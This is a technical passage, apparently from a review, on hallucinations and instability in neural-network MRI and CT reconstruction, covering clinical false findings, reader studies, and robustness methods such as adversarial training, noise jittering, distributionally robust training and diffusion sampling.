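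A rotation also changes what the scanner records. Rotating an object rotates its Fourier transform by the same angle, but the scanner keeps sampling the same lines. A fine detail that fell mostly on recorded lines may now fall between them, and a classical method could lose it too. Morshuis and colleagues attacked two networks, so their results cannot separate the loss due to the networks from the loss due to the sampling.

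### Scans unlike the training data

A hospital may use a network on patients or equipment that its training data did not cover. Darestani and colleagues tested such distribution shifts on the same four methods they had attacked: U-Net, VarNet, the untrained ConvDecoder and ℓ1 minimisation with wavelets. They expected performance to drop more for the trained networks, because the other two methods have only a few settings to tune, such as the weight of the sparsity penalty.

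They first trained or tuned every method on fastMRI knee scans and tested it on 18 knee volumes from the Stanford set. The Stanford scans have slices 0.6 mm thick instead of 3 mm, and the scanner recorded each knee as one volume instead of slice by slice. All the methods lost similar amounts of accuracy, measured by SSIM, so the best methods on the fastMRI scans were also the best on the Stanford scans.

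The similar losses don't prove that the networks depend as little on their training data as ℓ1 minimisation does. The Stanford slices are thinner, so they contain less tissue and give a weaker signal, which makes the images noisier and probably harder for any method. If this caused most of the loss, all four methods would lose about the same amount, trained or not. Training a second set of networks on Stanford scans and testing both sets on the same images would separate the effect of image difficulty from the effect of training data.

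The comparison also left out a failure that a hospital could encounter. VarNet estimates the missing measurements themselves, which made it particularly sensitive to the different frequency resolution of the Stanford data. Darestani and colleagues increased the resolution of the data by hand before testing VarNet. That was fair for comparing the methods on unfamiliar images, but a user unaware of the problem would have got worse results from VarNet than the published comparison suggests.

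In a second test, they trained on knees and tested on brains, and then the reverse. Again the methods lost similar amounts of SSIM, but the images differed in ways the scores did not reflect. In some brain scans, the two networks trained on knees left aliasing, the overlapping copies of anatomy that appear when a scanner skips measurements. ℓ1 minimisation also left aliasing, but with or without a shift. ConvDecoder was more stable. The trained networks had evidently learned to remove aliasing from knees, and this ability did not fully carry over to brains.

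Some scans are difficult for all the methods tested. Darestani and colleagues took 995 slices from the middle of 199 knee volumes and used a fifth reconstruction method, a network called i-RIM, to find the 100 it reconstructed worst. The other four methods also did worse on these slices than on average ones, all by a similar amount. The researchers attribute this to fine detail, which depends on high frequencies that an accelerated scan mostly skips. A poor result on one of these slices is therefore weak evidence against the method that produced it.

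### Small abnormalities that networks miss

An average SSIM is a poor guide to whether a particular lesion has survived. The trained networks recovered marked abnormalities in knee scans more accurately than ℓ1 minimisation, but even the best available method can miss something important. Darestani and colleagues cite a scan from the 2019 fastMRI challenge, a competition between reconstruction methods, in which every network failed to show a tear of the meniscus, an injury that may need surgery. According to Iagaru and colleagues, even some of the highest-ranked entries in the 2020 challenge produced hallucinations. Nobody had perturbed these scans, so serious errors do occur without an adversary.

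These failures need not be instabilities. When many different networks miss the same meniscal tear, the most likely reason is that the measurements contained very little trace of it. A classical method might well have missed it too, but it might have left a blur where a network might have produced a normal-looking meniscus. The squared error in that region could be the same for both, but a radiologist would be more likely to ask for another scan after seeing the blur.

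### False findings in hospital scans

Hospitals already use neural networks to reconstruct accelerated MRI scans, for example with Deep Resolve Boost from Siemens Healthineers. In *Deep Learning Reconstruction of Accelerated MRI*, Bosbach, Merdes and colleagues (2024) describe a 30-year-old man whose painful hip they scanned twice in one session, once conventionally and once with this product. The conventional images showed an intact joint, but the accelerated ones showed cartilage separating from the bone and a diffuse cartilage defect on the head of the femur.

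| Setting | Conventional scan | Accelerated scan |
|---|---|---|
| Scan time | 3 min 3 s | 2 min 3 s |
| Repeated measurements averaged | 2 | 1 |
| Acceleration factor | 2 | 3 |
| Acquired resolution | 0.44 × 0.63 mm | 0.24 × 0.27 mm |
| Slice thickness | 2 mm | 2 mm |

The second scan was only one minute shorter but much more demanding. At its finer resolution, each image element contains less than a quarter as much tissue, so the signal is much weaker, and there was no second measurement to average out the noise. Bosbach and colleagues did not compare the network with a classical reconstruction of the same accelerated data, which would have shown whether the defects came from the network or from the data.

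The false defects appeared in at least eleven consecutive images. Noise differs from slice to slice, so it is unlikely to have caused them alone. A systematic cause is more likely, such as a pattern the network learned from its training scans. If so, this was a hallucination but not an instability, because a slightly different measurement would have produced the same false defect. There is also a small chance that the finer scan showed real damage that the coarser one blurred. Bosbach and colleagues treated the conventional image as correct and report no surgical confirmation.

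A single case can't show how common such errors are. Hakim, Rohner and colleagues compared accelerated Deep Resolve Boost scans with standard ones in a larger study of brain imaging, *Deep Resolve Boost in 2D MRI for Neuroradiology*, in the *American Journal of Neuroradiology*. Iagaru and colleagues quote its main results:

| Finding in the accelerated scans | Share |
|---|---|
| Good or fair image quality | 94.5% |
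| Quality the same as or better than the standard scan | 95.7% |
| New artefacts | 84.8% |
| More pronounced artefacts | 27.3% |

If the first and third figures describe the same scans, at least 79 per cent of them had new artefacts and were still rated good or fair. The new artefacts were often in the brainstem and deep grey matter. The accelerated scans also had less clear outlines of the hippocampus, brainstem and cerebellum.

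The study's figure of 84.8 per cent counts artefacts of every kind, including ones that no radiologist would mistake for anatomy. It therefore doesn't establish that hallucinations in MRI are not rare, although Iagaru and colleagues cite the study as evidence of this. Hakim's group does show two patients whose accelerated images contained new spots in the temporal lobes that could pass for disease. Other images from the same examinations, including high-resolution 3D ones, confirmed that there were no lesions. A full examination therefore offers some protection, because a false detail in one set of images is unlikely to appear in the same place in all the others.

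### What a comparison by radiologists can show

A reader study, in which radiologists compare or rate images, can estimate how often problems appear in real patients, which an adversarial attack cannot do. But it is a poor test of instability, because the network's input differs a great deal between the accelerated and standard scans. The scans contain different measurements and noise, and the patient may have moved between them. A new artefact could come from any of these differences or from the network.

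A better test would reconstruct the standard and the accelerated data with both the network and a classical method. An artefact that appeared with both methods, but only in the accelerated data, would probably come from the missing measurements. One that appeared only with the network would suggest that the network caused it. To test for instability, experimenters could scan a patient several times with identical settings, or add a little realistic noise to one set of measurements many times, and see whether the artefact comes and goes or stays the same, which would make it a stable error.

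The number of patients also limits what a reader study can find. In *Deep learning MRI halves scan time and preserves image quality*, four neuroradiologists rated 113 pairs of conventional and Deep Resolve images from 26 patients on a five-point scale, without knowing which method had produced each image. Even if no false lesion appeared in any of the 26 patients' images, the true rate could still be as high as 11 per cent of patients, at 95 per cent confidence. Having 113 pairs does not lower this limit much if errors tend to recur in the same patient. Readers scoring image quality can also miss the most dangerous errors, because a convincing false detail does not make an image look worse.

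Haller and colleagues (2025) warn in *The current status of AI accelerated MRI techniques in clinical use* that AI-accelerated MRI can invent lesions or make them disappear at very high acceleration rates. They advise radiologists and health systems to evaluate these tools critically in their own practice. A low error rate at a modest acceleration would not show that the same product is safe when a hospital shortens the scan further.

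### Errors that look believable

In *Hallucinations in medical devices*, Granstedt, Kc and colleagues (2025) define a hallucination as an error that is plausible to the user. It is "impactful" if it harms the device's performance at its task and "benign" if it has no significant effect. Other errors are obvious and can be traced to a known weakness of the device. Granstedt, Kc and colleagues are scientists at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, but their research paper places no requirements on manufacturers.

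Two CT images in their paper show the difference. One has streaks because the scanner covered too few angles. The streaks are harmful but easy to recognise, so they are not a hallucination. The other was made by a network that sharpened an image whose resolution had been reduced fourfold. It contains two loops of bowel and some plaque-like spots that do not exist, which are evident only when the image is compared with a reference made from complete data.

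Granstedt and colleagues argue that a device with fewer harmful errors could lead to worse outcomes for patients if its errors were more believable. For example, suppose a classical method makes ten serious errors in 1,000 scans and radiologists notice nine of them, while a network makes four and radiologists notice one. The network has the lower error rate but misleads radiologists three times, compared with once for the classical method. Radiologists can also adapt to the predictable faults of classical methods, for instance by switching off a smoothing filter that seems to have blurred a lesion.

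Under this definition, the hallucination rate depends on the reader and the task as well as the network. A false spot might deceive a general physician but not a neuroradiologist, and it might matter for finding a tumour but not for measuring the size of a ventricle. Granstedt and colleagues leave open how plausible an error must be to count, and suggest studies with the relevant users could settle it. Classical methods can hallucinate too. A bright spike from TV minimisation would count if a radiologist took it for a calcification.

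They also write that devices are more likely to hallucinate if a small change in the input greatly changes their output. This may hold on average, but it can fail in individual cases. Iagaru and colleagues found a network that missed an anomaly however the noise varied. A search for the worst perturbation measures how much the output changes, not whether anyone would believe it. Granstedt and colleagues therefore prefer to measure how well users or algorithms perform a medical task, such as detecting a lesion, using images reconstructed from scans with diagnoses confirmed by follow-up. Such a test would count a false lesion whether it came from random noise, missing measurements or the network's training, but it would need many patients to detect rare false lesions.

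## What training for stability gains and costs

Developers can make a network more stable by training it on inputs altered with random noise or with perturbations found by search. Random noise helps reconstruction networks a lot but hardly helps classifiers, which suggests that the two are fragile for somewhat different reasons.

### Training classifiers on their own worst cases

Adversarial training lowers the average of the worst losses that an attacker can cause within a budget, instead of the average loss on clean images. Mądry and colleagues wrote this in 2017 as a problem with two levels:

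minimise over θ the average over (x, t) of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f(x + δ; θ), t) ]

The inner maximization is the usual attack on an image x with the correct label t, and the outer minimization adjusts the weights θ. For each batch of images, training runs PGD against the current network, then changes the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed images. The old perturbations may not fool the updated network, so the next batch needs new ones. With seven PGD steps per batch, each update takes eight gradient computations instead of one.

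Adversarial training can also lower accuracy on clean images. Suppose an image contains a strong pattern of size 1 that predicts its label 85 per cent of the time, and a faint one of size 0.02 that predicts it 95 per cent of the time. A classifier that relies on the faint pattern is right on 95 per cent of clean images, but an attacker with a budget of 8/255, or about 0.03, can reverse the pattern in every image and reduce the classifier's accuracy to zero. A classifier that relies on the strong pattern is right 85 per cent of the time with or without the attack. Adversarial training favours this second classifier, which ignores the faint pattern because it is a non-robust feature.

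On CIFAR-10, at a budget of 8/255, robust accuracy after adversarial training was 45.8 per cent for Mądry and colleagues' network and 61.6 per cent in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026). The two tests may not have used equally strong attacks, so the difference is only a rough measure of progress. Even at the higher accuracy, nearly four images in ten were misclassified after a change that is hard to see.

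Segmentation networks can gain a lot from adversarial training, but the starting point seems to matter. Croce and colleagues started from a classifier that already resisted attack and succeeded where the earlier method DDC-AT had failed. Their network's pixel accuracy on clean images was less than one percentage point below that of an ordinarily trained network, although pixel accuracy can hide losses on small objects. Perturbations transferred best between segmentation networks built on the same classifier, so the classifier's learned features probably cause much of the fragility in segmentation.

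### Why random noise helps reconstruction

Jittering means adding random noise to the inputs or measurements during training. In *Solving Inverse Problems With Deep Neural Networks*, Genzel and colleagues drew new noise for every scan on each pass through the training data. They varied the noise's strength at random between zero and a fixed limit so that one network would learn to handle many noise levels.

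They trained an iterative network, which alternates a U-Net with steps that fit the data, with and without jittering to see how much this mattered. The task was to reconstruct handwritten digits of 784 pixels from 300 random measurements. Without jittering, the error rose sharply once the adversarial perturbation reached about 15 per cent of the length of the measurement vector, but there was no such jump with jittering. The error curve comes from a single digit, so the exact threshold means little. A U-Net for CT trained without jittering showed the same weakness. At 1 per cent adversarial noise, it amplified distortions that were almost invisible in the crude reconstruction it received.

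Specialists call it an "inverse crime" to test a reconstruction method on simulated measurements without noise, because a method can reconstruct images exactly from such data and still be highly unstable. Genzel and colleagues point out that real scans can lead to the same mistake. Researchers often take a complete, noisy scan, compute the "true" image from it, and then delete some measurements to imitate a faster scan. The remaining measurements match the target image perfectly because both contain the same noise, so the network is never trained on measurement errors that it should ignore.

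Training on noise-free data can be dangerous because it can produce an unstable method. Suppose two sensors measure the same pixel x, so that without noise y₁ = y₂ = x. One method returns 0.5y₁ + 0.5y₂ and another returns 10y₁ − 9y₂. Both are perfect on noise-free data, so training on it doesn't distinguish between them. If the first reading rises by 0.1 and the second falls by 0.1, the first method's output doesn't change, but the second's rises by 1.9. Independent noise in the two readings grows about 13.5-fold in the second method and shrinks to about 0.7 of its size in the first. Even slight noise in the training data would therefore favour the first method, with almost no loss of accuracy.

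Scans of real objects contain redundancy of this kind. Handwritten digits vary in far fewer than 300 independent ways, so noise-free measurements of digits fill only a small part of the space of possible measurements. Training without noise doesn't determine how the network behaves outside that part, and an attacker can exploit its behavior there. This is probably why jittering helped so much in the ablation.

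Jittering, or adding noise to the training data, may also explain part of the disagreement about whether learned reconstruction is stable. Genzel and colleagues note that Antun and colleagues' networks do not seem to have been trained to handle noise. If so, the two groups tested networks that were trained differently, and each could be right about its own. But jittering can't supply the information that a limited-angle CT scan leaves out. After Huang and colleagues retrained their limited-angle network on noisy data, a search could still find a perturbation that erased a lesion from its output.

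For classifiers, training with random noise is a poor substitute for adversarial training, and it gave almost no protection in Goodfellow and colleagues' test on digits. Classifiers also receive redundant inputs, so the two-sensor example alone doesn't explain the difference, which probably comes from the training objective. In the example, both methods already fit the clean data perfectly, so even a slight penalty for sensitivity to noise determines which has the lower loss. A classifier, however, can usually lower its loss a little further by using one more faint pattern that predicts the label. Random noise mostly cancels when the classifier adds up thousands of pixels, so the penalty for using that pattern is too small to outweigh the gain.

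### Giving up weakly measured detail

Other instability comes from amplifying the weakly recorded parts of an image, and reducing it means losing detail. Raj and colleagues worked out how adversarial training affects a linear method in this situation. They minimised the squared error on clean measurements plus λ times the squared error under attack, for images whose components are uncorrelated with mean zero and variance one. To make the problem solvable, they limited the attacker to a single perturbation shared by all images.

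The best linear method then treats each component separately. Let s be the strength at which the scanner records a component (a singular value of A), and q the factor by which the method multiplies its measurement. Without an attack, the average squared error in that component is (1 − qs)². An attacker with a budget of ε does most damage by spending all of it on the component with the largest q, which adds q²ε². There is no cross term on average, because the shared perturbation makes the error larger for some images and smaller for others. For the component under attack, training therefore minimises

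(1 + λ)(1 − qs)² + λε²q²

Setting the derivative with respect to q to zero gives

q = s / (s² + λε²/(1 + λ))

This is the formula for the simplest form of Tikhonov regularisation, with α = λε²/(1 + λ), so in this simple case adversarial training gives the same result as a classical method. If several components are weak, they may share one reduced factor, while strongly recorded ones keep the exact value 1/s.

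Training for stability loses some real detail in the earlier example of a scanner that records 99 components at full strength and one at a tenth of that. The table gives the effect of training with λ = 1 when the true image has a detail of size 1 in the weakly recorded component. The last column adds the lost part of the detail to the shift caused by the attack, assuming the attacker chooses the sign that makes the two errors reinforce each other.

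| Budget ε | Factor q after training | Detail recovered | Shift with exact inverse | Shift after training | Total error after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 9.95 | 99.5% | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.05 | 8.89 | 88.9% | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| 0.1 | 6.67 | 66.7% | 1.00 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| 0.2 | 3.33 | 33.3% | 2.00 | 0.67 | 1.33 |
| 0.4 | 1.11 | 11.1% | 4.00 | 0.44 | 1.33 |

Training always reduces the shift, but the method loses detail as a result. With a budget of 0.05, the total error under attack is 0.56, higher than the exact inverse's 0.50. With a budget of 0.2, training lowers the error from 2.00 to 1.33, but ignoring the component altogether would give an error of only 1. The damping is not the best response here because it was calculated for a shared perturbation, and a real attacker can adapt to each image. Raj and colleagues acknowledge that a shared perturbation need not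 be the worst one for any image. In this example, the formula for a single weak component stops applying at a budget of about 0.42, where the component's factor would fall below those of the other components.

Jittering can produce the same damping. If every measurement has independent noise of variance σ², the best factor is s/(s² + σ²), so σ² replaces λε²/(1 + λ). To match training against an attack of length 0.1 with λ = 1, the noise in each measurement must have a standard deviation of about 0.07. Across 100 measurements, its total length is about 0.7, seven times that of the attack. Jittering can therefore protect a weak component, but only with noise much larger in total than the perturbation. Much weaker noise is enough to remove the avoidable instability in the two-sensor example.

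For deep networks, Raj and colleagues replaced the shared perturbation with a separate one for each scan, generated by a second network. They trained the two networks together, the generator to increase the reconstruction error within a soft limit on perturbation size, and the reconstruction network to handle both clean and perturbed measurements. The reconstruction network trains only on clean data at first, because perturbations made for a nearly random network would stop it from learning.

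They tested the method on digits, with 100 measurements for 784 pixels, and on photographs of faces, with 1,000 measurements for 12,288 pixel values. Under PGD attacks, it gave lower errors than ordinary training, a penalty on large weights, or a constraint that kept each layer's Lipschitz constant near 1 or below. With random Gaussian measurements, which record all their components at similar strengths, its advantage was roughly the same at every attack size, including on clean data. With cosine measurements, whose strengths vary more, the methods were almost equal on clean data and the gap widened as the attack grew.

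The linear theory predicts some loss on clean data, but none was visible. The ordinary networks may have been overfitted, in which case training on perturbed measurements could improve them as other regularisation does. An average error over digits and faces also barely reflects rare, faint details, which the theory predicts a robust method will lose first.

### Preparing for noise of an unknown kind

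The noise a network encounters in use may differ from the noise it was trained with. *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Learned Reconstructions in Inverse Problems* (van Maarschalkerwaart, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) trains networks against the worst distribution of measurements within a chosen distance of the training data. The method keeps the images fixed and varies only the measurements, which covers both noise and errors in the scanner model. The limit applies to the average change over the whole dataset, so the worst distribution can alter some scans a lot and others hardly at all. PGD training instead applies the same limit to every input.

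They prove that the worst root mean square error is at most

F + L√ρ

where F is the error on the training distribution, L the method's Lipschitz constant, and ρ the radius, or the largest mean squared change allowed. Suppose one method has F = 0.1 and L = 10, and another has F = 0.3 and L = 2. If √ρ is 0.01, the first has the lower bound, 0.20 against 0.32. If √ρ is 0.1, the second does, 0.5 against 1.1. A larger radius thus favours stability over accuracy on familiar data.

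The exact problem is hard to solve, so the group used an approximation that lies between jittering and a full attack. The training program draws several noisy versions of each measurement and gives the largest errors extra weight. For example, squared errors of 1, 1, 1, 1 and 5 have a plain average of 1.8, but the logarithm of the average of their exponentials is 3.46. Training therefore concentrates on the bad cases without a separate search for the worst one.

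Van Maarschalkerwaart and colleagues tested a U-Net trained in this way against one trained on ordinary squared error and Gaussian noise of a single strength, using blurred digits and small colour photographs. Their network had lower errors at high noise levels. On the digits, it also performed better with Poisson noise and with four types of blur absent from both networks' training. On the photographs, the ordinary network added false details as the noise grew. A separate test compared networks trained with a very small and a very large radius. As expected, the small-radius network was more accurate at low noise, while the large-radius network was better at high noise but produced smoother images.

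The ordinary network would have been harder to beat if it had trained on a range of noise strengths, as in the study by Genzel and colleagues. In the same comparison, the group measured stability by perturbing the input in random directions and averaging the change in the output. This measure can miss a single direction, among thousands, in which the network is unstable, so the results show resistance to random noise and changed blur, but not to adversarial perturbations.

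Their CT experiment shows another problem with measuring stability alone. They trained the ordinary network at 1,000 photons per measurement and tested both networks with as few as 30, which simulates a much lower radiation dose. The new network was more accurate, yet the ordinary one scored as more stable. The group thinks this is because the ordinary network returned much the same blurred image for every input.

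### Correcting a network's output with the data

Developers can also leave an unstable network as it is and build a correction around it. Wu, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Stabilizing Deep Tomographic Reconstruction*, did this with ACID, a method that repeats four operations:

1. The network reconstructs an image from the measurements.
2. A classical step makes the image sparser by shrinking small differences between neighbouring pixels.
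3. The forward operator computes what the scanner would have measured from this image, and the method subtracts the result from the real measurements.
4. The network reconstructs an image from the difference, and the method adds it to the current image before making the result sparser again.

Suppose the network's error is never more than half the size of the image it should return. The first pass then leaves an error of up to a half, the second reconstructs that error and leaves up to a quarter, and after ten passes less than 0.1 per cent remains. Wu and colleagues use an assumption of this kind to explain why the method converges. It's a strong assumption, because after the first pass the network has to reconstruct leftover errors, which may look nothing like the anatomy in its training images. The correction also can't fix errors in the kernel, because they don't affect the measurements,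 so the method relies on the network and the sparsity step to get that part of the image right.

The group applied ACID to Ell 50 and DAGAN, two of the networks that had failed Antun and colleagues' tests. ACID recovered inserted letters that the networks had blurred or lost, remained stable under perturbations made for the networks, and improved with more measurements. It also scored higher than classical sparse reconstruction in these comparisons. Leaving out the network, the sparsity step or the repetition made the images clearly worse. ACID therefore seems to combine what the network has learned about typical images with the stability of the classical method, but it requires much more computation, with 100 repetitions for CT and 300 for MRI.

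They also attacked the complete system on five images, with larger perturbations than those used against the networks alone, and the inserted details remained clear. This is better evidence of stability than resistance to perturbations made for one component. However, an exact gradient has to pass through every repetition, and the group says that unrolling the whole method often takes too much memory to be practical. The search may therefore have missed worse perturbations.

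A more serious weakness is how Wu and colleagues tuned ACID. They chose its two main settings separately for different test images. One setting, λ, was 0.76 for a clean CT image, 14 for the same image with a perturbation made for the network, and 60 for the same image with random noise. A hospital would not know which of these cases it had. The experiments show that good settings existed for each image, but a fair test of stability would fix the settings, or a rule for choosing them, before anyone perturbed the data.

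### More cautious sampling from a diffusion model

Diffusion models fill in missing parts of an image so convincingly that false details can be hard to notice. They start from random noise and remove it in many small steps. In each step of a reconstruction, the model first makes the image more like its training images, and a correction then brings it closer to the measurements. In *Hallucination-Aware Diffusion Sampling for Inverse Problems via Robust Prior Updates*, Jin, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue that false details can enter in the first part of the step, before the measurements have any influence.

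The remedy changes this first part and needs no retraining. The method takes a short step opposite to the model's proposed move, uses the model to compute a new move from there, and applies that new move from the original position. The two moves will differ if the proposed move depends heavily on the exact position. The correction towards the measurements keeps the same form.

The group compared its method, RPU, with DPS, the sampler it modifies, on 1,000 images per task. FFHQ is a dataset of faces, and "inpainting" means filling in a missing square. FID measures how closely a set of images resembles real photographs, and lower is better. The last column covers readers who could see the true image, and counts the images on which most of them preferred RPU, most preferred DPS, or neither method had a majority.

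| Task | PSNR, DPS | PSNR, RPU | FID, DPS | FID, RPU | Readers: RPU / DPS / tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FFHQ, inpainting | 19.72 | 20.40 | 45.44 | 50.35 | 102 / 10 / 888 |
| FFHQ, Gaussian blur | 17.71 | 17.84 | 33.54 | 36.61 | 25 / 4 / 971 |
| FFHQ, motion blur | 18.56 | 18.69 | 35.90 | 39.05 | 23 / 5 / 972 |
| ImageNet, Gaussian blur | 20.41 | 20.51 | 83.99 | 87.30 | 8 / 3 / 989 |

When readers had a preference on the face images, they mostly chose RPU, and this is unlikely to be due to chance. But even for inpainting, they saw no clear difference on 89 per cent of the images. The gain of 0.13 decibels on blurred faces corresponds to about 3 per cent less squared error. The ImageNet result does not clearly favour either method. On its motion-blurred images, readers preferred DPS on six and RPU on five.

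RPU's drawback is a worse FID in every row. Jin and colleagues note that its images can look slightly smoother, while sharp faces from DPS may have the wrong features. For a medical scan, the smoother image would usually be safer. In the inpainting task, however, the missing square covers about a quarter of the image, and no sampler can recover a feature that left no trace in the remaining pixels. A more conservative sampler can only fill the gap with less specific detail. The group did not search for perturbations of the measurements, so their results concern false details in ordinary use and do not show whether RPU would withstand an attack.
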